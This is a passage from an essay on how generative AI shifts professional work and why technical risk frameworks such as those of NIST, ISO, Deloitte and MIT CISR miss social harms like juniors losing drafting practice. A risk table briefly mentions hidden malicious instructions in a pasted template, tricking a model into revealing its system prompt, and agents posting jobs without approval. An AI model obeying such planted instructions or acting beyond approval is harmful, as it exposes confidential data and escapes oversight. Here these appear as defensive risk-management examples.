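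ChatGPT may not have caused all of this shift, which began almost immediately after the release, before most firms could have reorganised their programming around it. Employers may have acted in anticipation, but technology companies were also cutting staff at the time. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research showing that employers raise their requirements when the labour market is weak. A comparison with mechanical engineers can't rule out a slump that was specific to software and hit juniors hardest.

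The estimate also covers a period when AI could write much less code than it can today, so the current effect could be considerably larger. It could be smaller if cheaper software leads companies to build more of it and hire more people. Faulconbridge and colleagues cite one study that expects professional firms to need fewer people, particularly juniors, and another in which AI increased staff numbers because business grew.

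McKinsey Quarterly, the consulting firm's journal, describes an incentive to "hire seniors, automate juniors", which would remove the positions from which future seniors come. Some employers are trying to keep their junior intake steady. The journal reports that Bank of America has kept its 2026 intake of interns and new graduates at almost 4,000, the same as the year before, while redesigning their roles around AI. Keeping the number of recruits constant doesn't guarantee that they learn as much as earlier recruits did.

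### Who answers for a task that AI has done

An illustrator who draws a book cover for a publisher also vouches that she didn't copy the image, keeps the unpublished manuscript confidential and declines work that would breach her professional standards. The publisher may never list these duties separately because they come with hiring her.

Walkowiak and Potts (2024), in *Generative AI, Work and Risks in Cultural and Creative industries*, argue that AI separates a task from the duties that used to come with it. Organisations adopt AI task by task because it performs well. The paper's term for this is the *capability effect*. Responsibility for those tasks is then divided between people and machines, which Walkowiak and Potts call the *unbundling of responsibility*. They connect this unbundling with risks to privacy, cybersecurity, professional standards and intellectual property, among others.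 These risks existed before AI, but a person who did the whole task usually managed them along the way.

An image generator can take over an illustrator's drawing, but nobody can sue it, dismiss it or expel it from a professional body. The illustrator's other duties therefore fall to someone else, perhaps the art director who wrote the prompt, her employer or the company that made the software. The art director may be unable to carry them out. For example, she can promise not to copy another artist's work, but she doesn't know which pictures the generator was trained on or how closely its output resembles one of them.

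Organisations separated doing a task from answering for it long before generative AI. A partner in a law firm signs advice that a junior has drafted, and an editor takes responsibility for a reporter's article. But the junior has professional duties too, and risks her career if she hides a doubt from the partner. An AI assistant can explain its draft when the partner asks, but it has no career to lose, so the partner has to look for some of the problems that a junior would have raised.

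How much extra responsibility falls on the partner depends on how the firm uses AI. Faulconbridge and colleagues describe Mollick's (2024) scheme, in which people do some tasks themselves, delegate others to AI and check the results carefully, and automate the rest without checking. Careful checking makes a person responsible for a delegated task again, but it takes time. Mayer says managers at the consulting firm don't have time to verify everything their teams deliver. A firm can therefore believe it has delegated a task under supervision when in practice it has automated it.

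### What could change in professional firms

In Abbott's terms, the earlier AI tools in English law and accounting firms mostly helped with diagnosis, while generative AI can also attempt inference and treatment. In their 2026 agenda, Faulconbridge and colleagues list, among other uses, a law firm's chatbot that collects information from prospective clients. A lawyer then uses the information to decide whether to take the client on or refer them elsewhere.

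Faulconbridge and colleagues don't conclude that AI will take over the professions. They cite Pakarinen and Huising (2025), who argue that professional expertise depends on relationships and context that are hard to automate. A lawyer may know, for instance, that a client would rather lose some money than fall out with a supplier. Faulconbridge and colleagues also use Fleming's (2019) idea of *bounded automation*, which holds that politics and organisation limit what firms automate, even when the technology works and would save money.

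They therefore recommend studying how professionals and AI come to depend on each other, instead of listing the tasks each can do. On this view, expertise comes from people, software and routines working together. A lawyer who knows where an AI assistant tends to go wrong can produce better advice with it than an equally good lawyer who doesn't. The approach helps explain where advice comes from, but it is less useful for deciding who is to blame for bad advice, because clients and courts need a person or firm they can hold accountable.

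New groups can also appear between professionals and the technology. Waardenburg and colleagues (2022), whom the agenda cites, studied "algorithmic brokers", whose job was to help the developers and users of an AI system understand each other. The brokers unintentionally created new boundaries between developers and users. The same could happen in law firms with the technologists who set up their AI assistants, especially as these technologists become more involved in producing legal advice.

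AI could also disrupt how these firms earn money and govern themselves. Many law firms charge by the hour and employ several juniors for each partner. If AI can draft a document in minutes, the firm has fewer hours to bill and less reason to employ so many juniors. It may also need more money for technology. Partnerships have traditionally needed little outside capital, which has helped the professionals stay in charge. A firm that needs investors may adopt a more corporate structure, in which individual lawyers have less say over how they use AI. Faulconbridge and colleagues present these changes as possibilities to investigate and don't estimate how likely they are.

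### Whether employers or the technology decide

Nguyen and Mateescu of Data & Society, an American research institute, put more weight on employers. Their central claim in *Generative AI and Labor* is that AI's effect on work depends on how industries are organised and whose work they value. Whether a tool assists workers or replaces them depends on "who controls the technology and who has a choice in its use".

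In a call centre, for example, an AI system can learn from transcripts how experienced workers build rapport with customers, and then suggest replies to their colleagues. The same system could later answer customers without any workers. The employer chooses between these uses, and the workers whose conversations trained the system may have no say in that choice and no share in the savings.

According to Nguyen and Mateescu, employers can also use AI to justify cutting costs even when it saves little labour. Its output may need a lot of human correction. If managers cut a team because they expect AI to do the work, the remaining staff may end up correcting its output on top of their old tasks. Managers' beliefs about the technology, whether or not they are true, have then changed who does which work.

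The consulting firm fits this reading well. Its juniors do more senior work, but the firm decides whether to promote them and what to pay them, and so far it gets senior work at junior rates. The technology company fits less well, since its product managers started writing code on their own initiative. The employer's power matters more afterwards, when managers can require the extra coding or give the engineers enough time to review it.

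Westby and colleagues found that junior software vacancies fell mainly in larger firms and larger labour markets. They suggest that such firms have the resources to adopt new technology sooner and reorganise around it. But employers with many applicants can also more easily demand extra experience, so the finding could reflect either technology or employers' power. A better test would compare employers that have the same AI tools but different pay agreements, professional rules or levels of union membership. If occupational boundaries moved differently in those workplaces, as they did in the two hospitals with the same CT scanner, the technology couldn't be the whole explanation.

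In a law partnership, the most powerful people are themselves lawyers. The partners can keep the clients and the final judgement for themselves, give the drafting to AI and leave the checking to juniors. Defending lawyers' jurisdiction against outsiders may therefore do little for junior lawyers, who have reason to doubt that they will get to exercise the judgement that partners call the profession's real work.

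Firms wanted cheaper labour long before ChatGPT, so employers' power doesn't explain why so many boundaries began to move at about the same time. AI made it possible for Procter & Gamble's commercial staff to write technically balanced proposals on their own, which an order from management couldn't have done. But the company's managers will decide whether those staff still get an R&D colleague to work with.

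## How do technical risk frameworks work?

Someone usually has to approve a generative AI system before an organisation's managers decide who will use it and for what. That person often follows a *technical risk framework*, a method for finding and managing AI risk by examining a system's parts, chiefly its input data, model and outputs. Consultancies, business schools, governments and standards bodies have published such frameworks, and most share the same basic steps.

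### The common method

In the invented law firm, a risk manager might divide the AI assistant into the files it can search, the model that writes the drafts, and the drafts themselves. She then lists what could go wrong in each part, such as the assistant showing a lawyer another client's confidential file or citing a case that doesn't exist. For each problem, she estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. She then names a person responsible for it (the *risk owner*) and chooses a measure to make it rarer or less harmful (a *control*). After the launch, the firm monitors the assistant to see whether the controls work.

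The estimates rest on a simple formula:

**expected loss = probability × size of loss**

If the chance of a serious leak is 2% a year and a leak would cost £500,000, the expected loss is £10,000 a year. A control that halves the chance saves £5,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying for £3,000 a year but not for £8,000. Organisations can use the same calculation to compare different problems. If there is a 40% chance each year that an invented citation embarrasses the firm, at a cost of £20,000, the expected loss is £8,000, almost as much as for the leak. But the firm could easily survive the embarrassment, while a £500,000 loss might ruin it. Organisations therefore also decide how much risk they are willing to take, which is known as their *risk appetite*.

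The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, where risk combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good or bad. But figures for a new technology are hard to find. Toye Scott, Stiles and Debata (2022) warn in *Managing New Technology*, a review from Cambridge Judge Business School, that the risks may be uncertain and that experts may disagree about how to assess them. Many firms score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 instead of using percentages and money. This is easier, but without data the scores are still guesses.

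The resulting list of problems, estimates, owners and controls is called a *risk register*. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft guide for NIST, Witte (2026) explains how registers for individual systems can feed into a risk profile of the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the aim is to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks and divide resources among them all. Executives are unlikely to spend money on a problem that isn't in any register.

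### Data, algorithm and output

*Managing algorithmic risks*, published in 2017 by the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte, is an early and fairly typical framework. It divides an algorithmic system into input data, algorithm design and output decisions.

Input data can be biased, incomplete, outdated or irrelevant. The sample may be too small or too uniform, the collection method may be poor, or the training data may differ from the data the algorithm processes in use. For example, a bank might train a lending algorithm on data from an economic boom and then use it in a recession. Risks in algorithm design include biased logic, flawed assumptions, unsuitable modelling techniques, coding errors and coincidental patterns learned from the training data. Even when an algorithm is sound, people can misinterpret its output, use it for the wrong purpose or ignore the assumptions behind it.

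Deloitte traces these problems to human biases, technical flaws, usage flaws and security flaws. Relying on driver assistance as if the car could drive itself is an example of a usage flaw. Because algorithms change and are hard to understand, Deloitte recommends monitoring them continuously rather than periodically. It also recommends clear responsibilities, staff training, an inventory of algorithms and independent validation.

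This framework describes employees mainly as people who can cause or prevent errors. They can also be victims of an algorithm's errors, and Deloitte mentions discrimination in hiring and performance management. None of Deloitte's examples involves an algorithm that works correctly but makes an employee's job worse.

Deloitte wrote the framework for algorithms that predict or decide, such as those that approve loans. It still fits a generative assistant reasonably well, because an assistant also has training data, a design and outputs that people can misuse.

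### From a single model to the whole enterprise

Banks have the most experience with this kind of work. Since the financial crisis of 2008, they and their regulators have developed *model risk management*, a set of controls over the data, design, implementation and performance of individual models. Toye Scott and colleagues argue that other industries could use it too. They place it inside *enterprise risk management*, which covers all of an organisation's risks together. They treat model risk as part of operational risk, which is one of several areas managed at the enterprise level.

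Their review follows a model through four stages. At the *data* stage, an organisation has to find out whether it can get suitable data and lawfully use it. One North American hospital built a prototype AI system to improve patient care but couldn't introduce it because the data it needed was spread across twenty old computer systems.

The *design* stage covers safety, accuracy, fairness, usability and whether anyone can explain the model's results. Toye Scott and colleagues illustrate this stage with the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020, when the pandemic prevented students from taking their A levels. The algorithm tied students' grades to their school's past results, so an excellent student at a school with historically low grades couldn't get top marks. After a public outcry, the government went back to grades assessed by teachers.

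During *implementation*, the organisation tests the model under real conditions and then introduces it at scale. At the *performance* stage, it checks that the model keeps working as the world changes. The organisation also has to consider its models together, because an error in one can spread to another that uses its output.

Banks usually divide responsibility for these checks between three groups, an arrangement called the *three lines of defence*. The staff who build and own a model follow set procedures. A separate risk department tests their work, sometimes by building an alternative model and comparing the results. Internal auditors then check that both groups did their jobs, and report any concerns to the board.

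Toye Scott and colleagues already call for careful attention to the roles, aspirations and incentives of the people who operate these models. They describe a Siemens factory where workers could no longer plan their own work after scheduling software began to set the order of tasks. They also describe American radiologists who used an AI tool as a second opinion. The tool's results often differed from their own, and they could not find out why. They usually trusted their own judgement, so the tool mostly slowed their work.

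Toye Scott and colleagues point out that automating a process central to someone's job may create little model risk but considerable risk for the enterprise. The model can work well while the change disrupts people's jobs and working relationships. They recommend that an organisation introducing a very different model consult all affected groups, for instance through interviews, focus groups or surveys.

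However, the review treats the loss of skill and autonomy as more serious when it leads to mistakes than when it makes a job less satisfying. Its main example is airline pilots, who may be out of practice when the autopilot fails. It also doesn't explain how to turn staff consultation responses into an estimate that could go in a risk register next to the cost of a data breach.

Model risk management has another limitation for generative AI. Much of the practice was based on SR 11-7, American banking guidance that defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. That definition covers a credit score but not a letter to a client. According to Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026.

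American bank examiners now also have a framework specifically for AI, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a federal banking regulator. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" because a presidential order of September 2026 told agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The framework's 16 components include permitted use, human oversight, data governance, privacy, cybersecurity, vendors, testing and internal audit. None of the headings mentions the effects on bank employees' work.

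### MIT CISR's map of generative AI

A more recent framework deals with generative AI from the start. In *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, a January 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom map every component of a generative AI system in which risk can arise, from the training data to people's decisions about what to do with the output. The map draws on 62 interviews they conducted in the first half of 2025 with data and technology executives from 41 organisations.

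The main example is a hiring manager who asks an AI system to draft a job description. Even this simple request involves six components. Two more are involved if the employer connects its own data to the system or lets the system act by itself.

| Component | What can go wrong with the job description |
|---|---|
| Training data | The model has learned from outdated HR practices and biased language, so it lists requirements that are wrong for the industry or region. |
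| Foundation model (the general model that generates the text) | It states falsehoods convincingly, gives different answers to the same request, or behaves differently after the vendor updates it. |
| User prompt (the manager's request) | The manager gives too little context, includes confidential information, or pastes in a template that contains hidden malicious instructions. |
| System prompt (the employer's standing instructions to the model) | The instructions are so cautious that the draft is too bland to attract good candidates, or someone tricks the model into revealing them. |
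| Output | The draft contains inflated requirements or invented qualifications, and its polish makes them harder to spot. |
| Use | The manager posts the draft without careful review, and qualified people don't apply. |
| Company data | A search for typical salaries turns up what the executives earn. |
| Agents and tools | An agent collects requirements, checks salaries and posts the job on several sites without anyone approving it. |

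The salary problem can happen even if the AI system breaks no rules. The manager may already have had permission to open the file without knowing that it existed. Van der Meulen and colleagues explain that connecting AI to company data can expose gaps in access control that nobody had noticed, because the system makes files much easier to find.

Agents create risks that are hard to find by examining one component at a time. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe *autonomy creep*, in which an organisation gradually lets agents do more without reconsidering who oversees them. One agent might be allowed to read salary data and another to publish job advertisements. Each permission seems reasonable, but together the agents could publish a salary that nobody had approved. One executive said their organisation would be responsible for any action it took without verification.

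The briefing distinguishes between *embedded* and *enacted* risks. Embedded risks come with the technology, such as bias in the training data or a change in the model's behaviour after an update. An organisation can't remove these risks, but it can choose its vendors carefully, test their models independently and require notice of changes. Enacted risks arise from the organisation's own choices about how to set up and use the technology, such as which data staff may put into prompts, what an agent may do, and whether someone must check the output before acting on it. It can manage these risks through its own rules and controls.

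The distinction matters for social risk because an employer who gives drafting to an AI system and checking to a junior is also choosing how to use the technology. Any resulting losses would count as enacted risks. But the examples in the briefing concern prompts, safeguards, permissions and verification. They cover the job description's effects on candidates but not on the hiring manager, who might gradually stop working out for herself what a new colleague needs to be able to do.

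Some of the controls can also move occupational boundaries. One executive described a rule for staff who lack the expertise to challenge an AI system's output: "If not, you're not allowed to use GenAI." The rule is a sensible way to prevent errors, but in a law firm it could also reserve GenAI for senior lawyers. That might protect juniors' practice in drafting, or it might keep them from learning to use the tool. Tracking only the error rate would not show which of these effects the rule had.

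Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend that organisations make an inventory of all their generative AI tools. For each tool, the inventory should record the underlying model, the data the tool can access, who may use it and for what, where a human must review its outputs, and who is accountable. Organisations should also keep an audit trail of prompts, outputs and human interventions wherever AI influences a decision.

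The interviews are a good source on what technology executives worry about, though they can't show how often each problem occurs. The interviewees came from organisations on CISR's data research advisory board, and all were responsible for data or technology. Heads of human resources or hiring managers might have raised different concerns.

### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any industry. It lists the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Such a system should work accurately and consistently, put nobody in danger, withstand attacks and failures, and protect people's privacy. The people responsible for it should be open about it, answer for what it does, be able to explain its results, and limit harmful bias.

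Organisations pursue these characteristics through four functions. They *govern* by setting policies and responsibilities, *map* by establishing what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong, *measure* by testing and tracking the risks, and *manage* by deciding which risks to deal with and how. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which sets out these functions, states that the actions are not a checklist, so an organisation can choose the ones that suit it.

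The framework is less narrowly technical than its list of characteristics suggests. NIST calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical" and says that risks can arise from how people use a system, who operates it and the social setting. Its examples of harm to individuals include damage to psychological safety and economic opportunity, which could cover an employee whose job gets worse.

The framework's specific provisions about staff mostly concern their part in managing risk. Organisations should train their personnel, define who does what when people and AI work together, and make sure that operators are proficient. Another provision, on workforce diversity, concerns who takes part in managing AI risks. None of these provisions directly addresses whether a system takes away the tasks through which people learn their profession, although an organisation could add that question when it maps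 a system's effects.

NIST is revising the framework, but its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still offers version 1.0 for download. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision could therefore drop or rewrite the provision on workforce diversity.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, *NIST AI 600-1*, with 12 categories of risk. Four concern harmful content: confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods); dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others include data privacy, information security, information integrity, intellectual property, environmental impacts, harmful bias and homogenisation, and problems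 with components from outside suppliers.

The remaining category, *human-AI configuration*, comes closest to addressing professional work. It covers people who trust an AI system too much, avoid it without good reason, treat it as human or become emotionally attached to it. This includes a junior lawyer who accepts a bad draft because she trusts the assistant, but it is much less clear that it includes one who checks every draft properly and never learns to write one. The profile also mentions effects on labour markets as an example of risks that reach beyond any single system or organisation, but gives them no category of their own.

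### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI as a whole. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. Unlike NIST's framework, it sets requirements that an independent auditor can certify an organisation against.

To meet the standard, an organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its AI risks, monitor the results, conduct internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation, suppliers and the responsible use of AI systems. Another annex suggests objectives to consider, including fairness, safety, security, privacy, robustness, transparency and accountability, and possible sources of risk, such as the level of automation, but the standard has no fixed list of risk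 categories.

The standard refers to workers more directly than NIST's profile does. In addition to the ordinary risk assessment, organisations must assess how their AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The guidance on this *impact assessment* names workers among the groups that may need specific protection, along with children, elderly people and people with impairments. It also mentions employment opportunities as one of the economic effects to consider.

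A law firm could therefore use the impact assessment to examine how its assistant affects junior lawyers. But the standard lets each organisation decide how to carry out the assessment and how detailed to make it. The certificate applies to the management system, so a client can't conclude from it that the firm has looked at how its juniors learn.

### Academic schemes

Researchers have used similar divisions to study how risks affect each other. Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra (2025), in *Navigating ethical minefields*, sorted 14 risks of generative AI into input, training and output modules. The risks include manipulated prompts, biased data, copyright infringement, toxic outputs and *hallucinations* (another word for confabulations). Their diagram of the system also has a module for the tools used to deploy it.

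They then asked 15 AI developers, 15 policymakers and 15 end users to rate how strongly each of the 14 risks influences each of the others, on a six-point scale from no influence to very high influence. Each person gave 182 ratings. They used these to calculate which risks mainly cause others and which mainly result from them. Biased data, for instance, can lead to biased outputs. This could help an organisation decide where to act first, since dealing with a cause may also reduce its effects. The groups differed most over manipulated prompts, biased data and biased outputs.

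The ratings show what 45 people believe about the links between risks, not how strong those links are in practice. The respondents worked from a list that the researchers had prepared from the literature and expert feedback. End users could say how much toxic outputs matter, but the questionnaire had no place for an unlisted risk to their own occupation.

*Managing the risks of generative AI*, a review of 76 articles in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, starts from the enterprise instead. It identifies 36 risks of ten types and relates them to six management functions, including human resources. One type is the interaction between people and generative AI. The review also discusses *shadow* use, meaning use outside official control. A framework organised by management function at least gives the head of human resources a part in the assessment.

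### What these methods do well

Technical frameworks work best when someone can compare a system's output with a correct answer. A law firm, for example, can count the false citations in a hundred of its AI assistant's drafts and repeat the count after every update. To decide how often to check a predictive model, an organisation can test it on data of different ages, as Toye Scott and colleagues describe. If the model does well on data from one year ago but badly on data from two years ago, the organisation should review and retrain it about every 18 months.

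The frameworks are also good at preventing leaks, because an organisation can check who has access to which files before it connects those files to an AI system. With an inventory like the one van der Meulen and colleagues recommend, the hiring manager's employer could have discovered that she had access to the executives' salaries before she came across them.

Bias is harder to deal with because people disagree about what is fair, but a framework can at least require an organisation to choose a measure and apply it. The measures that Toye Scott and colleagues discuss include whether a lending model approves the same share of applicants from each group and whether its errors are equally common in each group. Suppose a bank approves half of the men and half of the women who apply, and 5% of the approved men but 10% of the approved women fail to repay. The model is fair by the first measure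 but not by the second. Applying both measures shows the bank this conflict, but the bank still has to decide which measure matters more.

The greatest benefit of adopting a framework may be accountability. Toye Scott and colleagues describe a well-known entrepreneur who complained publicly that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times higher than his wife's, although her credit score was better. Customer service staff at Goldman Sachs, which ran the credit model, had no access to it and couldn't challenge its decision. His wife's limit eventually went up, but the model stayed the same. The reviewers think the bank should have trained these staff to recognise such problems and pass them to experts who could explain the model's behaviour or suspend it. Named owners and audit trails serve the same purpose for generative AI. They restore some of the responsibility that, as Walkowiak and Potts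 argue, becomes detached when AI takes over a task.

These are good reasons to use a framework, but neither Deloitte nor van der Meulen and colleagues measured whether organisations that follow their advice have fewer incidents. Putting someone in charge of risk can even increase it. Toye Scott and colleagues cite a study by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), which found that American banks took on more risk after appointing chief risk officers, partly because other staff became less careful once they knew that risk was somebody else's job.

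## Why do technical risk frameworks miss social risks?

Technical risk frameworks include few checks on what an AI system does to the jobs of the people who use it. This could be an omission that a few more questions would fix, or frameworks of this kind may be unable to capture the risk however many questions they include. A firm needs to know which is true, because in the second case it would need a different method rather than a better form.

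The argument that technical risk frameworks miss social risks combines five claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. A system can cause social harm even when its outputs are correct. The harm can build up slowly, without any incident to log. It can come from the combined effect of many tools, while the firm assesses each tool separately. Its size depends on what the change means to the people affected. It can also fall on an occupation or on people the firm hasn't hired yet, neither of which the risk register covers.

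### Ten juniors and a contract tool

An invented example shows how a register can miss such a harm. Ten junior lawyers each draft 20 contracts a month, and 5% of the contracts go out with an error that costs the firm £5,000 on average. The expected loss is:

**200 contracts × 5% × £5,000 = £50,000 a month**

The firm then buys an AI tool that takes over 80% of the drafts, and the overall error rate falls to 2%:

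**200 contracts × 2% × £5,000 = £20,000 a month**

The register shows a saving of £30,000 a month, but it does not record the practice that juniors lose. Each junior now writes four contracts a month instead of 20, which comes to 96 over two years instead of 480.

The firm could calculate the cost of giving juniors back some of this practice. If 5% of the juniors' own drafts still contain errors and the overall rate is 2%, the tool's error rate must be 1.25%. Each draft that moves from the tool back to a junior therefore adds £187.50 in expected losses. If every junior wrote ten contracts a month instead of four, expected losses would rise by £11,250 a month, and each junior would write 240 drafts over the two years. Because the register records the cost of these extra drafts but assigns them no value, any cost looks too high.

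Ninety-six drafts may be plenty if they are the hardest ones and a senior colleague discusses each with the juniors. The juniors may also learn from checking the tool's work. So the tool may do them no harm, but the firm couldn't learn that from its register either.

### Good contracts, less practice

Researchers on fair algorithms have already examined the idea that a system can pass its tests and still fail the people around it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticise their own field for judging software by its inputs and outputs and leaving out the social setting, a mistake they call an *abstraction error*. They argue that fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace, of which the software is only one part.

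Their main example is software that American judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date. Its developers might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below a certain level if judges apply the recommended thresholds. But judges follow the recommendations inconsistently, and some ignore them. If a judge overrules the software more often for one group than for another, disparities may exceed that level even though the software works as it did in testing.

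The software can also change how the judge sees her role. Selbst and colleagues describe a *ripple effect trap*, in which designers overlook how a new technology alters the behaviour and values of the people already there. They want designers to consider "the judge's perception of her role and expertise", and her power relative to others in the court. They cite, among other precedents, Barley's study of the CT scanners, which became a resource in existing struggles between radiologists and technologists.

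The paper is about algorithmic fairness and doesn't discuss professional training, but its reasoning also applies to what juniors learn. Two firms could use the same contract tool and send out identical contracts. At one, juniors write a critique of each draft before a senior sees it, while at the other they only check the citations. The first group would probably learn more, but no test of the contracts could show this, because the contracts are identical.

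Most frameworks, however, cover more than outputs. The MIT CISR map by van der Meulen and colleagues, for example, has a category for enacted risks, where a firm could list "juniors lose drafting practice". If a framework has such a category but doesn't list this risk, that is only an omission.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) propose a more systematic way to look beyond outputs, with three layers of evaluation. The *capability* layer covers the system and its technical parts, the *human interaction* layer covers the people who use it, and the *systemic impact* layer covers wider effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, for instance, researchers can test how often a system produces falsehoods, whether people believe them, and whether public trust in the media suffers.

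For the contract tool, the capability layer would include its error rate. The human interaction layer would include whether juniors can still find errors after a year of checking its drafts, and the systemic layer would include whether the profession is training enough competent reviewers. A good result at one layer doesn't guarantee a good result at the next.

When Weidinger and colleagues collected safety evaluations of generative AI up to October 2023, they found that most assessed the capability layer. Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare, and few covered socioeconomic harms. The survey is three years old, so the balance may have shifted, and it included only evaluations that the researchers and their reviewers knew of. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, think these gaps can be closed, which also suggests that evaluators left social risks out rather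 than being unable to assess them.

Their proposal doesn't make clear who should examine the juniors' learning. They think application developers are best placed to study human interaction, and that governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study systemic effects. A law firm that buys a finished tool is neither a developer nor an outside body, but it's the only party that can see how its juniors spend their days.

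### No date on which the harm happened

Many organisations learn about AI failures through incident reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that several companies are setting up teams to deal with AI incidents, often staffed by people with a background in responding to security incidents. Incident reports can miss a problem such as juniors getting too little drafting practice, because it develops gradually, whereas a security breach usually has a date and a list of affected files.

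Public records of AI harm are also biased towards events. The AI Incident Database, which Paeth and colleagues review, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm "event" in which an AI system is implicated. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that each entry collects media reports about the same event. By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. A newspaper is unlikely to report that a junior lawyer wrote four contracts last month, so the absence of such cases from the database is little evidence of how common they are. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that AI harms in general are systematically underreported.

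Even dramatic harms can be hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that it's unclear when its problematic parts came into use. It's also hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Other harms are spread over thousands of people and are "potentially unobservable at the individual level". The database's editors still include these cases, but find them among the hardest to analyse and compare.

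Slow harm can still be recorded despite these difficulties. The OECD, which runs its own AI incident monitor, uses a definition of an incident that includes a "circumstance" or a series of events as well as a single event. It also has a separate category for hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database likewise accepts "issues", meaning harms that have yet to occur or be detected. Because the harm is slow, a firm has reason to track trends rather than wait for an incident, for example by counting how many contracts each junior drafts every month.

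It's harder to know when to act on a trend. Weidinger and colleagues cite *Collingridge's dilemma*, which is that early evaluation has more influence on a technology but later evaluation is more accurate. A firm that waits until its first AI-trained juniors become reviewers will have good evidence, but by then it will have trained several more groups the same way. It could instead set a threshold for action at, say, 200 drafts in two years. That number would be a guess, as are many of the 1-to-5 scores already used in risk registers.

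### Each tool passes alone

According to Weidinger and colleagues, the practice of assessing parts separately came from industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly controlled settings. Engineers examined how each component could fail and treated the sum of these assessments as an assessment of the whole. The researchers argue that this doesn't work for complex systems in which people and software interact freely.

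Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a junior lawyer's 40-hour week consists of 12 hours of research, 14 of drafting, 6 of writing up meetings and 8 of talking with clients and colleagues. Over three years, the firm buys one tool for research, another for drafting and a third for meeting notes. Each assessor reviews one tool and sees that it leaves at least 26 hours of the junior's week unchanged, but together the three tools do work that used to fill 32 of the 40 hours.

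The failure to look at tools together is probably one of the easiest omissions to fix, and fixing it requires no new theory. Banks already consider *aggregate model risk*, which Toye Scott and colleagues define as the additional risk that arises from an organisation's whole portfolio of models. The inventory that van der Meulen and colleagues recommend lists tools one by one, but a firm could sort the entries by job and add up the hours. The firm would also have to ask staff about the tools they use without permission, since the inventory would miss them.

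Some combined effects are harder to add up than hours. In *Generative AI and the social fabric of organizations*, published in *Strategic Organization*, Baygi and Huysman (2025) criticise a debate that centres on productivity, creativity and employment, warning that such "discrete, short-term metrics" can obscure other effects. In lecture slides that draw on the article, Huysman says that generative AI can stop expertise, trust and sociality from flowing through an organisation, and asks whether the future of work is a "collection of one-man bands".

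According to a news item from VU Amsterdam, colleagues used to build trust by exchanging knowledge and ideas, but some of these exchanges no longer happen because people can ask a tool to brainstorm or find information instead. Skipping one question to a colleague does no harm, and the tool may even give a better answer. Any harm would come from thousands of skipped questions across all the tools an organisation uses, and an assessor who examines one tool has no reason to count them.

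AI use could also strengthen these ties. A support engineer who finds answers faster may have more to share, and her colleagues may come to her more often. To detect either effect, a firm would have to study who talks to whom, which can be done but is different from assessing a tool.

### The same 96 drafts can mean different things

The fall from 480 drafts to 96 could be a relief to one junior and a serious loss to another, just as the German bank's loan software suited the newcomers but not the experienced consultants. A firm can ask its staff what a change means to them, but to enter their answers in a risk register it has to score the severity of the loss, and people in the firm disagree about that. A junior may think drafting is central to legal work, while a partner calls it administration. A paralegal may be glad that juniors no longer have it to themselves. Anyone who enters 4 out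 of 5 for severity is taking a side in that disagreement.

Selbst and colleagues found the same problem with fairness and named it the *formalism trap*. They argue that fairness depends partly on procedure and context, and that people can legitimately keep disputing what it means. Dismissing someone because of their race is illegal, but dismissing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. A measure that records only outcomes would give both cases the same result. Similarly, a junior who chose to give up drafting and one whose firm took it away may both write 96 drafts, but they haven't suffered the same loss.

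The researchers describe two situations in which adding detail to a model won't help. In one, people dispute the concept or its meaning keeps shifting. In the other, the model would need more information than anyone could obtain, for instance about human preferences. Professional identity plausibly has both problems. Lawyers disagree about what a lawyer is, and AI may change their views, as internet search changed how librarians saw their profession. A firm that measures harm by today's idea of a lawyer may be using a standard that the profession will drop in five years.

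This claim therefore shows a limit in principle, though a fairly narrow one. A register can record that juniors feel they have lost something and that partners disagree, but even with better data it can't settle how much the loss should count. Technical frameworks already face the same limit when they deal with bias, since someone has to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. Weidinger and colleagues argue that every evaluation involves such choices, and that a threshold for what is acceptable is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable process, such as an inclusive deliberation that gives weight to the people affected.

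### People who aren't in the register

Junior staff can complain to the firm today, but the people who will be clients and reviewers in 2034 can't. An enterprise risk register may also miss harms to them, because it normally lists risks to the enterprise itself.

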